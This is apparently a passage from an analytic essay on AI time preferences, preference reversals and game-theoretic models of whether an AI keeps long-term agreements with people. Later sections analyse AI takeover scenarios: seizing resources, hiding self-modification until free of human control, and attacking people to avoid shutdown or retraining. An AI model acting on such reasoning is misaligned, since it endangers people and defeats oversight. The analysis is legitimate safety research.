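Some individual answers are hard to reconcile with any degree of patience. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning first, it preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week. At an earlier step of the same search, when offered $85, it had mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Playing a heroin patient, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, then switched to the later payment at $925, although it still argued in its written reasoning for taking the money today. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control.

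Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the stable preferences that people have. That seems right about the two Qwen models, but the comparison with people is uneven. On the questionnaire, people's answers were 96% consistent with a single k, not much higher than the 89% for Qwen3-4B and 93% for Qwen3-8B. The models' large inconsistencies appeared in the boundary search, and the human figures don't come from that test.

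### Whether there is a discount function to find

Other experiments found more basic disorder. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters. They offered the models sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days, and presented the options in both orders. They then estimated how the chance of choosing the later reward depends on the delay, d, and the premium for waiting, r, which is the extra amount as a fraction of the sooner sum.

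A hyperbolic discounter who could have the sooner sum today is indifferent between the two rewards when r = kd, where r is the premium for waiting, k is the discount rate and d is the delay. At the human k of 0.013 per day, someone wants a 39% premium to wait 30 days and 78% to wait 60. Whatever the exact formula, the required premium should rise with the delay. For Qwen3-4B it fell, and most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, but even its curve changed when the researchers switched its written reasoning on or off.

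When Tak and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason about a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. Its poor handling of delay therefore isn't due to a general inability to compare numbers.

Another study conflicts with the finding that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbola. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from six companies a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment came in one week, and its amount fell from 20 cents to 13 cents down the list. Each model had to name the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. GPT-4o's answers to the same query were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues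 compare models like it to random number generators. By contrast, xAI's Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial.

The studies disagree partly because of which models the researchers included. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent curves, so the trend they found towards hyperbolas applies only to the rest. They also found that larger models are more orderly, which fits the failures of small ones. But that finding doesn't explain GPT-4o's results, or why Qwen3-8B is the most orderly model in one experiment and rarely reaches a flip point in another.

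The methods differ in ways that could explain these cases. Mazeika and colleagues pool many answers, and pooling can produce a smooth curve from erratic choices as long as larger rewards make waiting somewhat more likely on average. The boundary search follows one item at a time, so a single odd answer can send it to the wrong place. And $1,000 over five years may simply prompt different text from 20 cents over three weeks. (People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a difference between the two tests isn't by itself a sign of incoherence.)

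The most plausible reading is that some models have a discount function that describes their average answers to one kind of question but doesn't carry over reliably to other kinds. Such a function may be enough to predict a model's average answer to the next question about $1,000, but not how it would value a century of solar energy.

### Order, deadlines and newer models

Pooling results can also hide a model's tendency to choose options by their position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, and varied which option came first. When the prompt set no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it came second but only 23% of the time when it came first. The average of 62% looks like a mild preference for waiting but mostly reflects the order of the options.

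Two of the more capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option at least 92% of the time in either order. GPT-5.4 chose it 83% or 92% of the time, depending on the order, and was more likely to wait for larger amounts, waiting in 62.5% of cases for $100,000 and in every case for $300,000. Giving up $20,000 in six months for $100,000 in ten years is a return of about 18% a year, so GPT-5.4's choices suggest a discount rate around or below that. These choices are better evidence of an orderly preference than the small models' choices, although three amounts and one pair of dates can't establish a discount curve.

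In other prompts, the researchers set a deadline for receiving the money. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option in 82% of cases with a two-year deadline. It was failing to apply the deadline, but would seem extremely patient to someone who looked only at how often it waited. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending almost entirely on which option was listed first.

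Models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family respected these deadlines in 95–100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so with a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", because they switch from nearly always choosing the sooner option to nearly always choosing the later one at exactly ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly about the deadline would switch at the same point, because the later reward arrives at ten years. There is better evidence for a crude rule in the smaller Claude models, which, unlike Claude Opus 4.7, went back to choosing by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

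### Looking for the preference inside a model

If a model's answers are unreliable, its internal activity may be a better guide to its preference between sooner and later rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text through a stack of layers. They trained simple classifiers to detect from each layer's activity whether the text favoured the short or the long term, and the best, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they copied one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the choice changed. These methods, and two that trace influence through the network, all pointed to layers 17 to 35.

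Within those layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed clusters ordered by length. Just before the model began its answer, this graded information collapsed into a nearly binary signal, short-term or long-term. This may be why a model that represents a range of durations still makes such coarse choices.

The researchers also tried to change the preference directly by adding a fixed pattern of activity, derived from the classifier, to one layer at a time. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely. A stronger version of the pattern degraded the text.

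They call this evidence suggestive, which is fair, because the pattern could change how much weight the model gives to later rewards or just make it write in a more long-term style. In open-ended answers, the steered model shifted from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy, which fits either explanation. The same layers also carry information about unrelated things, such as how many errors a chain of arithmetic contains. The same model chose by position when it had a deadline to respect, so finding where its choices come from doesn't show that they express a stable discount rate.

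### From answers about dollars to an agent's goals

Even if a model showed the same stable discount curve in all of these tests, it would still be unclear what we could infer about an agent that uses the model to pursue a goal for months or years.

Because the rewards are money, the choices can reflect an interest rate instead of time preference. A language model answering a questionnaire has no bank account and nothing to buy, so it faces no interest rate and has no obvious use for the $1,000. Its answer may instead follow what people write about such choices, including what economics textbooks recommend.

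The effects of role-play support this explanation. Mazyaki and colleagues told their models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how far the implied discount factor moved. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which reason before answering, shifted almost as far as possible in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to think about the future. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also waited more when told to act as a finance minister, and less when told to imagine living through a disaster.

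The models gave patient, future-oriented answers both when told to act as an AI and when told to act as a finance minister. Mazyaki and colleagues take the answers given as an AI to mean that the models have adopted a future orientation for themselves. But nobody would infer from the other answers that the models had adopted a finance minister's outlook. "AI" may be another character whose likely answers the models can supply.

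The test also can't distinguish between the levels of patience that matter for long agreements. Waiting three more weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 is a return of about 140% a year. A town that discounts at 5% a year and an agent that discounts at 0.1% would both choose to wait, and would answer all eight questions identically.

The disaster prompt comes closest to separating hazard from impatience, since it changes the risk but not the delay. But it describes scarce resources as well as an uncertain future, and someone short of food has a good reason to take money early even if the later payment is certain.

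Stated choices might still matter for behaviour. An agent that runs on a language model often plans in text, and if it writes that immediate cash is better because of "liquidity", it may act accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues found that, more than 60% of the time, the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, with the option that ranked highest in their forced choices. Both kinds of answer are still text about imaginary situations, though, and a model's stated preference can contradict its choice even within one answer. Asked to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days, Qwen3-4B in its patient role wrote that it would prefer the $14, and then chose the $280.

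Training may also give an agent goals that a questionnaire doesn't measure. For example, rewarding a model for completing long software projects could make it careful about consequences weeks ahead in a project without changing how it answers questions about cash. Conversely, a model could recommend saving for retirement but take shortcuts in its own work that cause problems a week later.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues list multi-step tasks among the questions their work leaves open. A more informative experiment would let an agent choose between resources it can use for its goal, such as an hour of computing time today or three hours next week, during a project long enough for the difference to matter. The experimenter could vary the delay, the chance that the later hours arrive, and whether the agent or a successor would use them. If the agent, without being told to, gave up its own hours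 so that a successor could have more, its goal would probably extend beyond its own lifetime.

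## Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

An agent that is patient today may still break a promise in fifty years if it isn't time-consistent, because its preference between outcomes at two future dates can change as the dates get closer. An agent that discounts hyperbolically, as GPT-4o appeared to do in one experiment, may have this problem.

Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that weights a payment t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 at once and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the payments are the same, but it now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

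### A sincere promise that fails

The same reversal can happen with a promise to leave a resource alone. Suppose an agent with these weights, now counted in years, promises the town not to touch an energy reserve until year 60. If it keeps the promise, it gets 100 units in year 60. If it breaks the promise in year 50, it gets 60 units then and nothing later.

| Year in which the agent considers the choice | Value of 60 units in year 50 | Value of 100 units in year 60 | What it prefers |
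|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 1.64 | Keep the promise |
| 36 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Indifferent |
| 45 | 10.0 | 6.3 | Break the promise |
| 50 | 60.0 | 9.1 | Break the promise |

For 36 years the agent intends to keep its word, so a perfect lie detector would detect no lie when the parties sign.

An exponential discounter doesn't change its mind in this way. At 5% a year, it values 100 units ten years away at 61, so it plans to wait and does. At 6%, it values them at 56, so it plans from the start to break the promise. This is no better for the town, but the town could in principle discover the plan before signing.

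### Agents that foresee the reversal

Economists call an agent *naive* if it doesn't realise that its preferences will change, and *sophisticated* if it does. In Miller and Yampolskiy's illustration, a naive person plays video games today, sincerely planning to clean their room tomorrow, and does the same the next day. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow.

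Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent's problem as a game in which a different player, with its own discount weights, moves at each step. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once, or take 1 and leave the next choice to its later self. The later self can either take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then another 3 a step later. The agent's initial weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 at 8, the rewards 1 then 3 at 2 + 3 = 5, and the rewards 1, 1 then 3 at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But the later self's weights for the remaining two steps are 3 and 1, so it prefers to take the 3 and stop (9 against 6). A naive agent passes up the immediate 4 because it expects to follow the path worth 9, and ends up on the one worth 5. A sophisticated agent predicts its later self's choice and so takes the 4 at once.

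So foresight can make an agent less cooperative. It might demand part of the desert at the outset because it doesn't trust itself to leave the desert alone later. It would also give something up for a lock, meaning a way to bind itself. In the energy reserve example, the agent in year 0 values keeping the promise 0.46 units more than breaking it, so a sophisticated agent would immediately give up as much as 0.46 units for a reliable lock. A naive agent would see no reason to give up anything, but it should accept a lock that requires no sacrifice, since it expects never to want to break the promise.

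Knowing the discount weights of a sophisticated agent, one that foresees its own behaviour, may not be enough to predict what it will do. A naive agent that looks only at the present step and the next will postpone a growing reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter find that a sophisticated agent with the same outlook has two stable plans. It can act at odd-numbered steps, which gives it a reward of a half, or at even-numbered steps, which gives it two thirds. If the agent at each step is treated as a separate player, the first player could choose the better plan, but in general nothing guarantees that the players will settle on the same one.

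### Which discount functions are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter also prove which discount functions avoid reversals. Their agent can have a different list of weights at each age, with one weight for each future date. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaled copy of the first, over the dates that remain. Rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same number. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the ratio of Tuesday's weight to Wednesday's is 3 to 2 on Monday but 2 to 1 on Tuesday, so the second list is not a rescaled copy of the first.

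The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that if the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting prevents preference reversals. The ratio between any two weights must stay the same when both dates are one period closer, so each extra period of delay has to multiply the weight by the same factor.

But an agent can also attach its weights to calendar dates, and then any set of weights will keep its preferences consistent, provided that the agent keeps using the same set. It could give 2070 twice the weight of 2069, and 2071 no weight at all, without ever changing its mind. An agent's horizon can therefore grow with its age without inconsistency. An agent that becomes more patient as it gets older will reverse some of its plans, unless its younger self already gave later dates the same relative weights.

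Small departures from consistency do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the less an agent's discount weights differ from one time to another, the less it can lose, as judged by its original preferences. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter therefore can't cause a serious reversal. But the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a slight shift every year might matter over a century.

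### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown hazard

An agent can discount hyperbolically without being impatient or inconsistent. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered rewards that might disappear before anyone collects them, where the risk of disappearance is constant over time but the agent doesn't know how high it is.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the calculation. At a hazard rate of λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall chance of surviving t years is

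∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards.

This is the hyperbolic formula. With a k of 5% a year, a benefit a century away has a weight of 17%, compared with 0.7% if the hazard were known to be 5% a year. Survival for a century is likely only if the hazard is low, so low hazards dominate the average at long delays. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly derive a discount rate that falls with the waiting time from doubts about whether a promised payoff is credible.

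An agent of this kind needn't reverse, because it learns from surviving. If it is still there after s years, the hazard is probably low, and its chance of surviving another t years is

(1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)).

For every remaining date, this is the original weight multiplied by 1 + ks, so the new weights are proportional to the old ones, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Suppose that in the Monday and Tuesday example all the discounting came from an unknown hazard, with a k of 1 per day. On Tuesday the agent would give a one-day delay a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, so it would value the 30 at 20 and wait.

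Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs correctly is time-consistent under any pattern of hazard, as long as its pure time preference is exponential. Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model therefore can't explain why people give in to temptation as a date approaches. The model predicts that they will become more willing to wait.

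Whether an artificial agent with this curve reverses its preferences therefore depends on whether it updates its estimate of the risk as it survives. Fedus and colleagues built agents that estimate rewards under many exponential discount factors at once and combine the results into a hyperbolic estimate. In one test, an agent chose between paths of different lengths while facing a hidden risk of dying that varied from run to run. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. But the agent made only one choice per run, so it could not reverse its preference. If it reapplied the same curve at every step without learning from its survival, it would be inconsistent, even if the designer had a good reason for choosing the curve.

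### Would an advanced AI be inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This treats the discount function as something like a random draw, so the conclusion depends on which functions could be drawn. If the discount depends only on delay, only exponential curves are time-consistent, and they are a vanishingly small minority. But any set of weights attached to fixed dates is consistent. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and doesn't care when, is also time-consistent because it gives every date the same weight.

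Training isn't much like a random draw either, because developers who use a fixed γ have chosen the one consistent curve that depends only on delay, although the trained agent may not adopt it. Inconsistency can also make an agent lose resources, so competition can select against it. Suppose the agent in the Monday and Tuesday example already owns a claim to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it will give up 1 unit to exchange this claim for 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it values the 30 at 15, so it will sell that claim for 15.5. It preferred each trade at the time, but it ends up with 15.5 after giving up 1, when it could have kept 16.

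Miller and Yampolskiy also consider an AGI that takes its preferences from people. Inconsistency is more likely in that case because many human preferences are inconsistent, but "almost certainly" is too strong for a utility function that emerges in training. An agent could also fail Lattimore and Hutter's exact test and still discount so nearly exponentially that its reversals hardly matter.

### Fixing the weights by date

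An agent that can modify itself might remove the inconsistency. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the modification. Each calendar date then keeps the weight it had when the agent made the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday, and the agent still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10. The agent with an unknown hazard reaches the same relative weights by learning from its survival.

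The modified agent becomes more patient as time passes. When it makes the change, it gives a benefit ten years away 9% of the weight of an immediate one. A century later, it gives a benefit that is then ten years away 91% of the weight of an immediate one.

The timing of the change matters to anyone relying on the agent's promise. If the agent with the energy reserve makes the change in year 0, it will keep its promise. If it waits until year 40, it will already prefer to break the promise (5.5 against 4.8), and the change will make that preference permanent.

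Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not modify itself, at least initially:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, perhaps because they thought the function was safe.
- It may not want to change, either because it dislikes altering its preferences or because the change would interfere with its other goals.
- It may prefer to constrain its later self by other means, such as reducing that self's intelligence or access to information.
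- It may be hiding its ability to modify itself until it is free of human control.
- It may be in such a hurry to claim resources across the universe that even a few nanoseconds' delay is too costly.
- Relativity may leave it without a single measure of elapsed time, since a copy that travels near the speed of light ages more slowly.

Developers have good safety reasons to stop an AI from rewriting its own goals, so such restrictions matter for a desert on Earth, where relativity and a race across the universe matter little. An inconsistent agent under such a restriction would need some other way to bind itself.

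### People reverse too

Dasgupta and Maskin describe two human examples from earlier economists. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. Some people start saving money for Christmas early in the year but then spend it on a summer holiday. Some savers avoid this by using an account they can't draw on before Christmas.

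It is less clear how often people's preferences truly reverse. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. According to Halevy, all the experiments of this kind that he knew of in 2005 took place on a single date, so researchers had inferred the reversal without observing it. He also cites experimental evidence of limited demand for ways to commit oneself. (Naive people wouldn't want them either, so low demand doesn't show that people are consistent.)

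A change of mind can also be sensible. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch only one bush. Blackberries are worth more than raspberries but usually ripen later. The bird waits for the blackberries at first, partly because they might ripen early. Each day that they don't, an early meal becomes less likely, and eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. It could have planned the switch from the start, so it isn't being inconsistent.

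Governments can reverse their preferences by following their own discounting rules. Suppose a finance ministry discounts at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years and 1% a year after that, always counting from the date of the decision. Today it prefers 100 units of energy in year 41 to 80 in year 31, because it discounts the ten-year gap at 1%, which makes the 100 units worth 91 in year 31. When year 31 arrives, it discounts the same gap at 3.5%, values the 100 units at 71, and takes the 80 instead.

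### Groups with different discount rates

A group's preference can reverse even if none of its members' preferences do. Suppose half the town discounts at 1% a year and half at 15%, and the council averages the values that the two halves place on each option. It faces the same choice as the agent, between 60 units in year 50 and 100 in year 60. The patient half always prefers to wait for the 100, while the impatient half always prefers the 60. Today the average values are 18 for the 60 and 28 for the 100, so the council prefers to wait. The impatient half gives both options almost no value, so the patient half's preference decides the outcome. In year 50 the impatient half values the later 100 at only 25, which brings its average value to 58, and the council takes the 60.

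Whether a group's preference reverses depends on how the group decides. If the town held a majority vote between the two options, nobody's vote would change over the years, so the result would change only if the electorate changed.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves an impossibility result that applies to AI systems serving several people. The system's combined preferences should meet the usual standards for choice under uncertainty, be time-consistent, and rank two plans equally whenever every person does. The method for combining them should also work whoever the people are and take each of them into account. No method can meet all these conditions if the people's discount factors can differ and their relative weights stay fixed.

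Suppose Alice is indifferent between two plans and Bob isn't. Only Bob's preference can then affect the system's choice between them, so the system has to discount as Bob does. If instead Bob is indifferent and Alice isn't, it has to discount as Alice does. It can't do both if their discount factors differ.

The same problem arises for a single agent with two aims. In Pitis's example, a day of play is worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 and playing every day is worth 1.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice each day and so plays forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

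Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each day, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. On the second day, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work.

This solution would be politically difficult for a town, because after 50 years the impatient half's weight would be about 0.15% of the patient half's. Pitis also notes that full consistency lets the first generation dictate to all later ones, and suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, the first decision-maker gets a value of 3.200 under full consistency and 2.635 with no commitment to past preferences. If past preferences keep 90% of their influence at each step, the first decision-maker still gets 3.105,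 and the agent works for only 14 days before it starts to play occasionally.

### Binding early

The best time to ask a party to bind itself is before its preference reverses. In year 0 of the energy reserve example, a sophisticated agent would give as much as 0.46 units for a lock. By year 50, it would give as much as 51 units to escape. The lock has to hold against an agent that wants to break it far more than it ever wanted it, and that may have become much more capable since. A written promise isn't enough by itself. The agent has to give up some control over the resource, as the Christmas saver does, perhaps through escrow or staged payments.

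The town has a similar problem, because the council that has to honour the agreement won't be the one that signed it. A law does little to hold the town to the agreement if the next council can repeal it, but making the law impossible to repeal would bind people who never agreed to it.

How long a commitment needs to last depends on how patient the parties are. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year places about 77% of its total weight on the next thirty years, so a thirty-year commitment protects most of what they care about. An agent that discounts at 0.1% a year places only 3% on those years, and would want a commitment lasting centuries.

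Binding can also prevent a party from responding to new information. If the blackbird had locked itself into waiting for the blackberries, it couldn't have switched when they failed to ripen early. The parties can allow for this by listing in the agreement the events that would release them, such as the failure of the site. They could also state their preference between the same two dated options every few years. If one of them starts to favour the earlier option without having learned anything relevant, the likely cause is that its date is closer, which shouldn't be grounds for release.

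## When an AI gains by keeping a long-term agreement

A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps because it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, with no court or government to enforce it. Whether people could have such an agreement with an AI depends on what the AI would lose by breaking it and how much weight it gives to that loss.

### How repetition enforces an agreement

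The standard model is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

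If the players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose one player follows a *grim trigger* strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Against this player, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ). Defecting from the start brings 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. Because δ is the effective discount factor, a patient player who expects the game to end soon has as much reason to defect as an impatient one. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) credits the general result, that patience can make cooperation the best strategy, to work by Friedman in 1971 and by Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986.

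The result requires that the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, neither can lose anything later by defecting in that round. Both will defect in round ten whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement with a fixed expiry date has this weakness unless the parties expect to deal with each other afterwards. In the desert example, the town will have had its full hundred years by the time it has to hand over the land, and will have no selfish reason to do so unless it still wants something from the agent.

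### Thompson's condition

Thompson applies this reasoning to the superhuman AI in his models, which wants the zinc that people mine. The AI can seize everything at once and get S, but people then produce less or leave, so it gets only s in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every period, leaving people enough that they stay and keep mining. He assumes that S > T > s.

Holding back is worth T/(1−δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1−δ). Multiplying both by 1−δ shows that the AI holds back if T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs, or

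δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the threshold is 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values holding back at 300 and seizing everything at 190, so it holds back. An AI with a δ of 0.5 values them at 60 and 110, so it seizes everything.

If a period is a year, an AI doesn't need much patience to meet a threshold of 0.78, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 29%. The town, at 5%, would easily meet it. But the length of a period depends on how quickly a breach starts to hurt the AI. If people took a decade to cut production, the AI would need a δ of 0.78 per decade, which is a discount rate of about 2.5% a year.

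Even an AI with no impatience can fail to meet the condition if it might be replaced. Suppose its δ is 1, it cares only about what it collects itself, and its developer has a 30% chance of replacing it each period. Its effective discount factor is then 0.7, which is below the threshold. It can expect 100 in total from holding back (30/0.3) and about 123 from seizing everything. A developer that often replaces its models may therefore remove their reason to keep agreements, unless each model also cares about what its successors collect.

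The AI also needs more patience if it depends less on people. In this table, S stays at 100, T stays at 30, and only s changes.

| AI's income per period after seizing everything (s) | Lowest δ at which it holds back | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 29 | 0.986 | 1.4% |
| 30 or more | None | None |

Once s reaches T, the AI does better by breaking the agreement, however patient it is, because it takes the immediate gain and then gets at least as much in every later period as it would have by keeping the agreement. This could happen if the AI learned to run the mines with robots as productively as people do. Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, which rules this case out, so his result holds only for an AI that still needs people.

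### Sanctions, rivals and a single dominant AI

People are best off in Thompson's model when a government can still punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to respond. They can take the zinc back and impose a fine, limit the AI's electricity and computing power, cut its internet access or keep a bond that it posted for good behaviour. The AI would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished, so it buys if it expects people to punish theft. Its patience makes no difference, because the game has only one round.

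The threat is credible only if punishing the AI costs people less than putting up with the theft. If punishment costs them 20, the AI can take 15 and expect no response. Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. Tolerating one theft may be reasonable, but an AI that could take 15 repeatedly might take most of what people own. People might then do better to punish the first theft at a loss to deter later ones.

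If the AI is too strong to punish, people may still be able to leave. Thompson imagines equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their mining capacity to a rival that takes less, and the local AI's income falls to s. If it takes only T, they stay. The AI takes only T if it meets the patience condition above.

This protection requires a rival that takes less and doesn't collude with the local AI. It also requires people to have something they can move. They can take their skills and some of their machines with them, but not a desert or an ore deposit, so the threat of leaving protects an agreement about labour much better than one about land.

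Thompson then considers a single dominant AI with no rivals. It can take whatever it likes, but its future income depends on how much people produce, which gives it what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest* in their productivity. If it is patient enough, under the same condition as before, it taxes people instead of taking everything. It might even accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, since people produce more when they expect to keep more.

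The restraint in these games is very different from honouring a fair bargain. In the games with rivals and with a single dominant AI, Thompson assumes that the AI earns less per period from buying zinc than it would after taking everything, so it never buys, however patient it is. In another of his games, a patient AI does buy, because people produce very little unless it pays in advance. T is the amount the AI steals, and his argument also covers slavery, since a patient owner would feed and educate people if this made them produce more. For the town, this means an agreement can be self-enforcing only if it leaves the agent more each year than the agent could get after breaking it.

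### When patience favours breaking the agreement

In Thompson's games, a breach brings a quick gain but reduces later income, so a patient agent has more reason to keep the agreement. A breach can also bring a loss now and a lasting gain. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from Thompson.

Suppose the agent could break the agreement by seizing a durable resource, such as a stretch of desert. It would lose 50 units once, through fighting and lost goodwill, and then gain 1 extra unit every year forever, starting next year. If the agent's yearly discount factor is δ, the extra income is worth δ/(1−δ) today. This exceeds 50 only if δ is above 50/51, or about 0.98, which corresponds to a discount rate below 2% a year, so only a very patient agent would break the agreement.

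The next table compares this breach with the one in Thompson's model (S = 100, T = 30, s = 10) at three annual discount rates.

| Discount rate | Net gain from seizing the output | Net gain from seizing the durable resource |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | −47.5 |
| 5% | −330 | −30 |
| 0.1% | −19,930 | +950 |

The agent at 40% would seize the output and leave the desert alone, and the agent at 0.1% would do the opposite. The agent at 5% would keep both agreements. More patience makes an agent care more about its long-run income, so it makes the agent more trustworthy only when that income is higher with the agreement than without it.

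Hazard also has opposite effects in the two cases. If the agent with the 0.1% discount rate had a 2% chance each year of losing the desert again, the extra income would be worth about 47, less than the cost of seizing the desert. In Thompson's model, a higher risk of replacement makes the AI more likely to seize everything. Guaranteeing an agent a secure future could therefore protect an agreement about a yearly harvest but endanger one about land. For land, the town would do better to make seizure more expensive or its proceeds easier to recover.

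### Turning one conflict into many trades

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could give AI systems a stake in continued cooperation. They propose allowing AIs to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can.

Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has a reason to disable people before they can shut it down or retrain it, which gives people another reason to attack first. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because an attack aims to disable the other side permanently.

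Threatening the AI with legal penalties would add little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because the winner of an attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3 units, and a side that breaches and has to pay damages gets 2. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking.

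If an agent discounts too heavily from one trade to the next, no number of trades will make it prefer trading to attacking, although Salib and Goldstein, who leave out discounting, say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1−δ), where δ now applies from one trade to the next. This exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a year, even an agent that discounts at 0.1% a year would value trading forever at about 3,000 and would prefer to attack. With 100 trades a year, an agent that discounts at 5% a year would value this at about 6,150 and would prefer to trade. Frequent trade can therefore make up for impatience, and Salib and Goldstein expect AIs and people to make billions of contracts.

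Two features of the model make trade look safer than it may be. An attack at any point sets the attacker's total at 5,000, as if it lost everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker could keep its past earnings, so its restraint should depend on future trades rather than past ones. The 5,000 is also a fixed sum, whereas captured land and computers would keep producing. Patience would then increase the value of attacking as well as trading, as in the desert example.

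Peace isn't guaranteed even if trade is worth more to both sides. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000 instead of nothing), so each side needs some assurance that the other means to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could provide it by granting AIs rights early, before they are dangerous. People could still make weak AIs work for them, so giving that up to trade with them would show an intention to cooperate.

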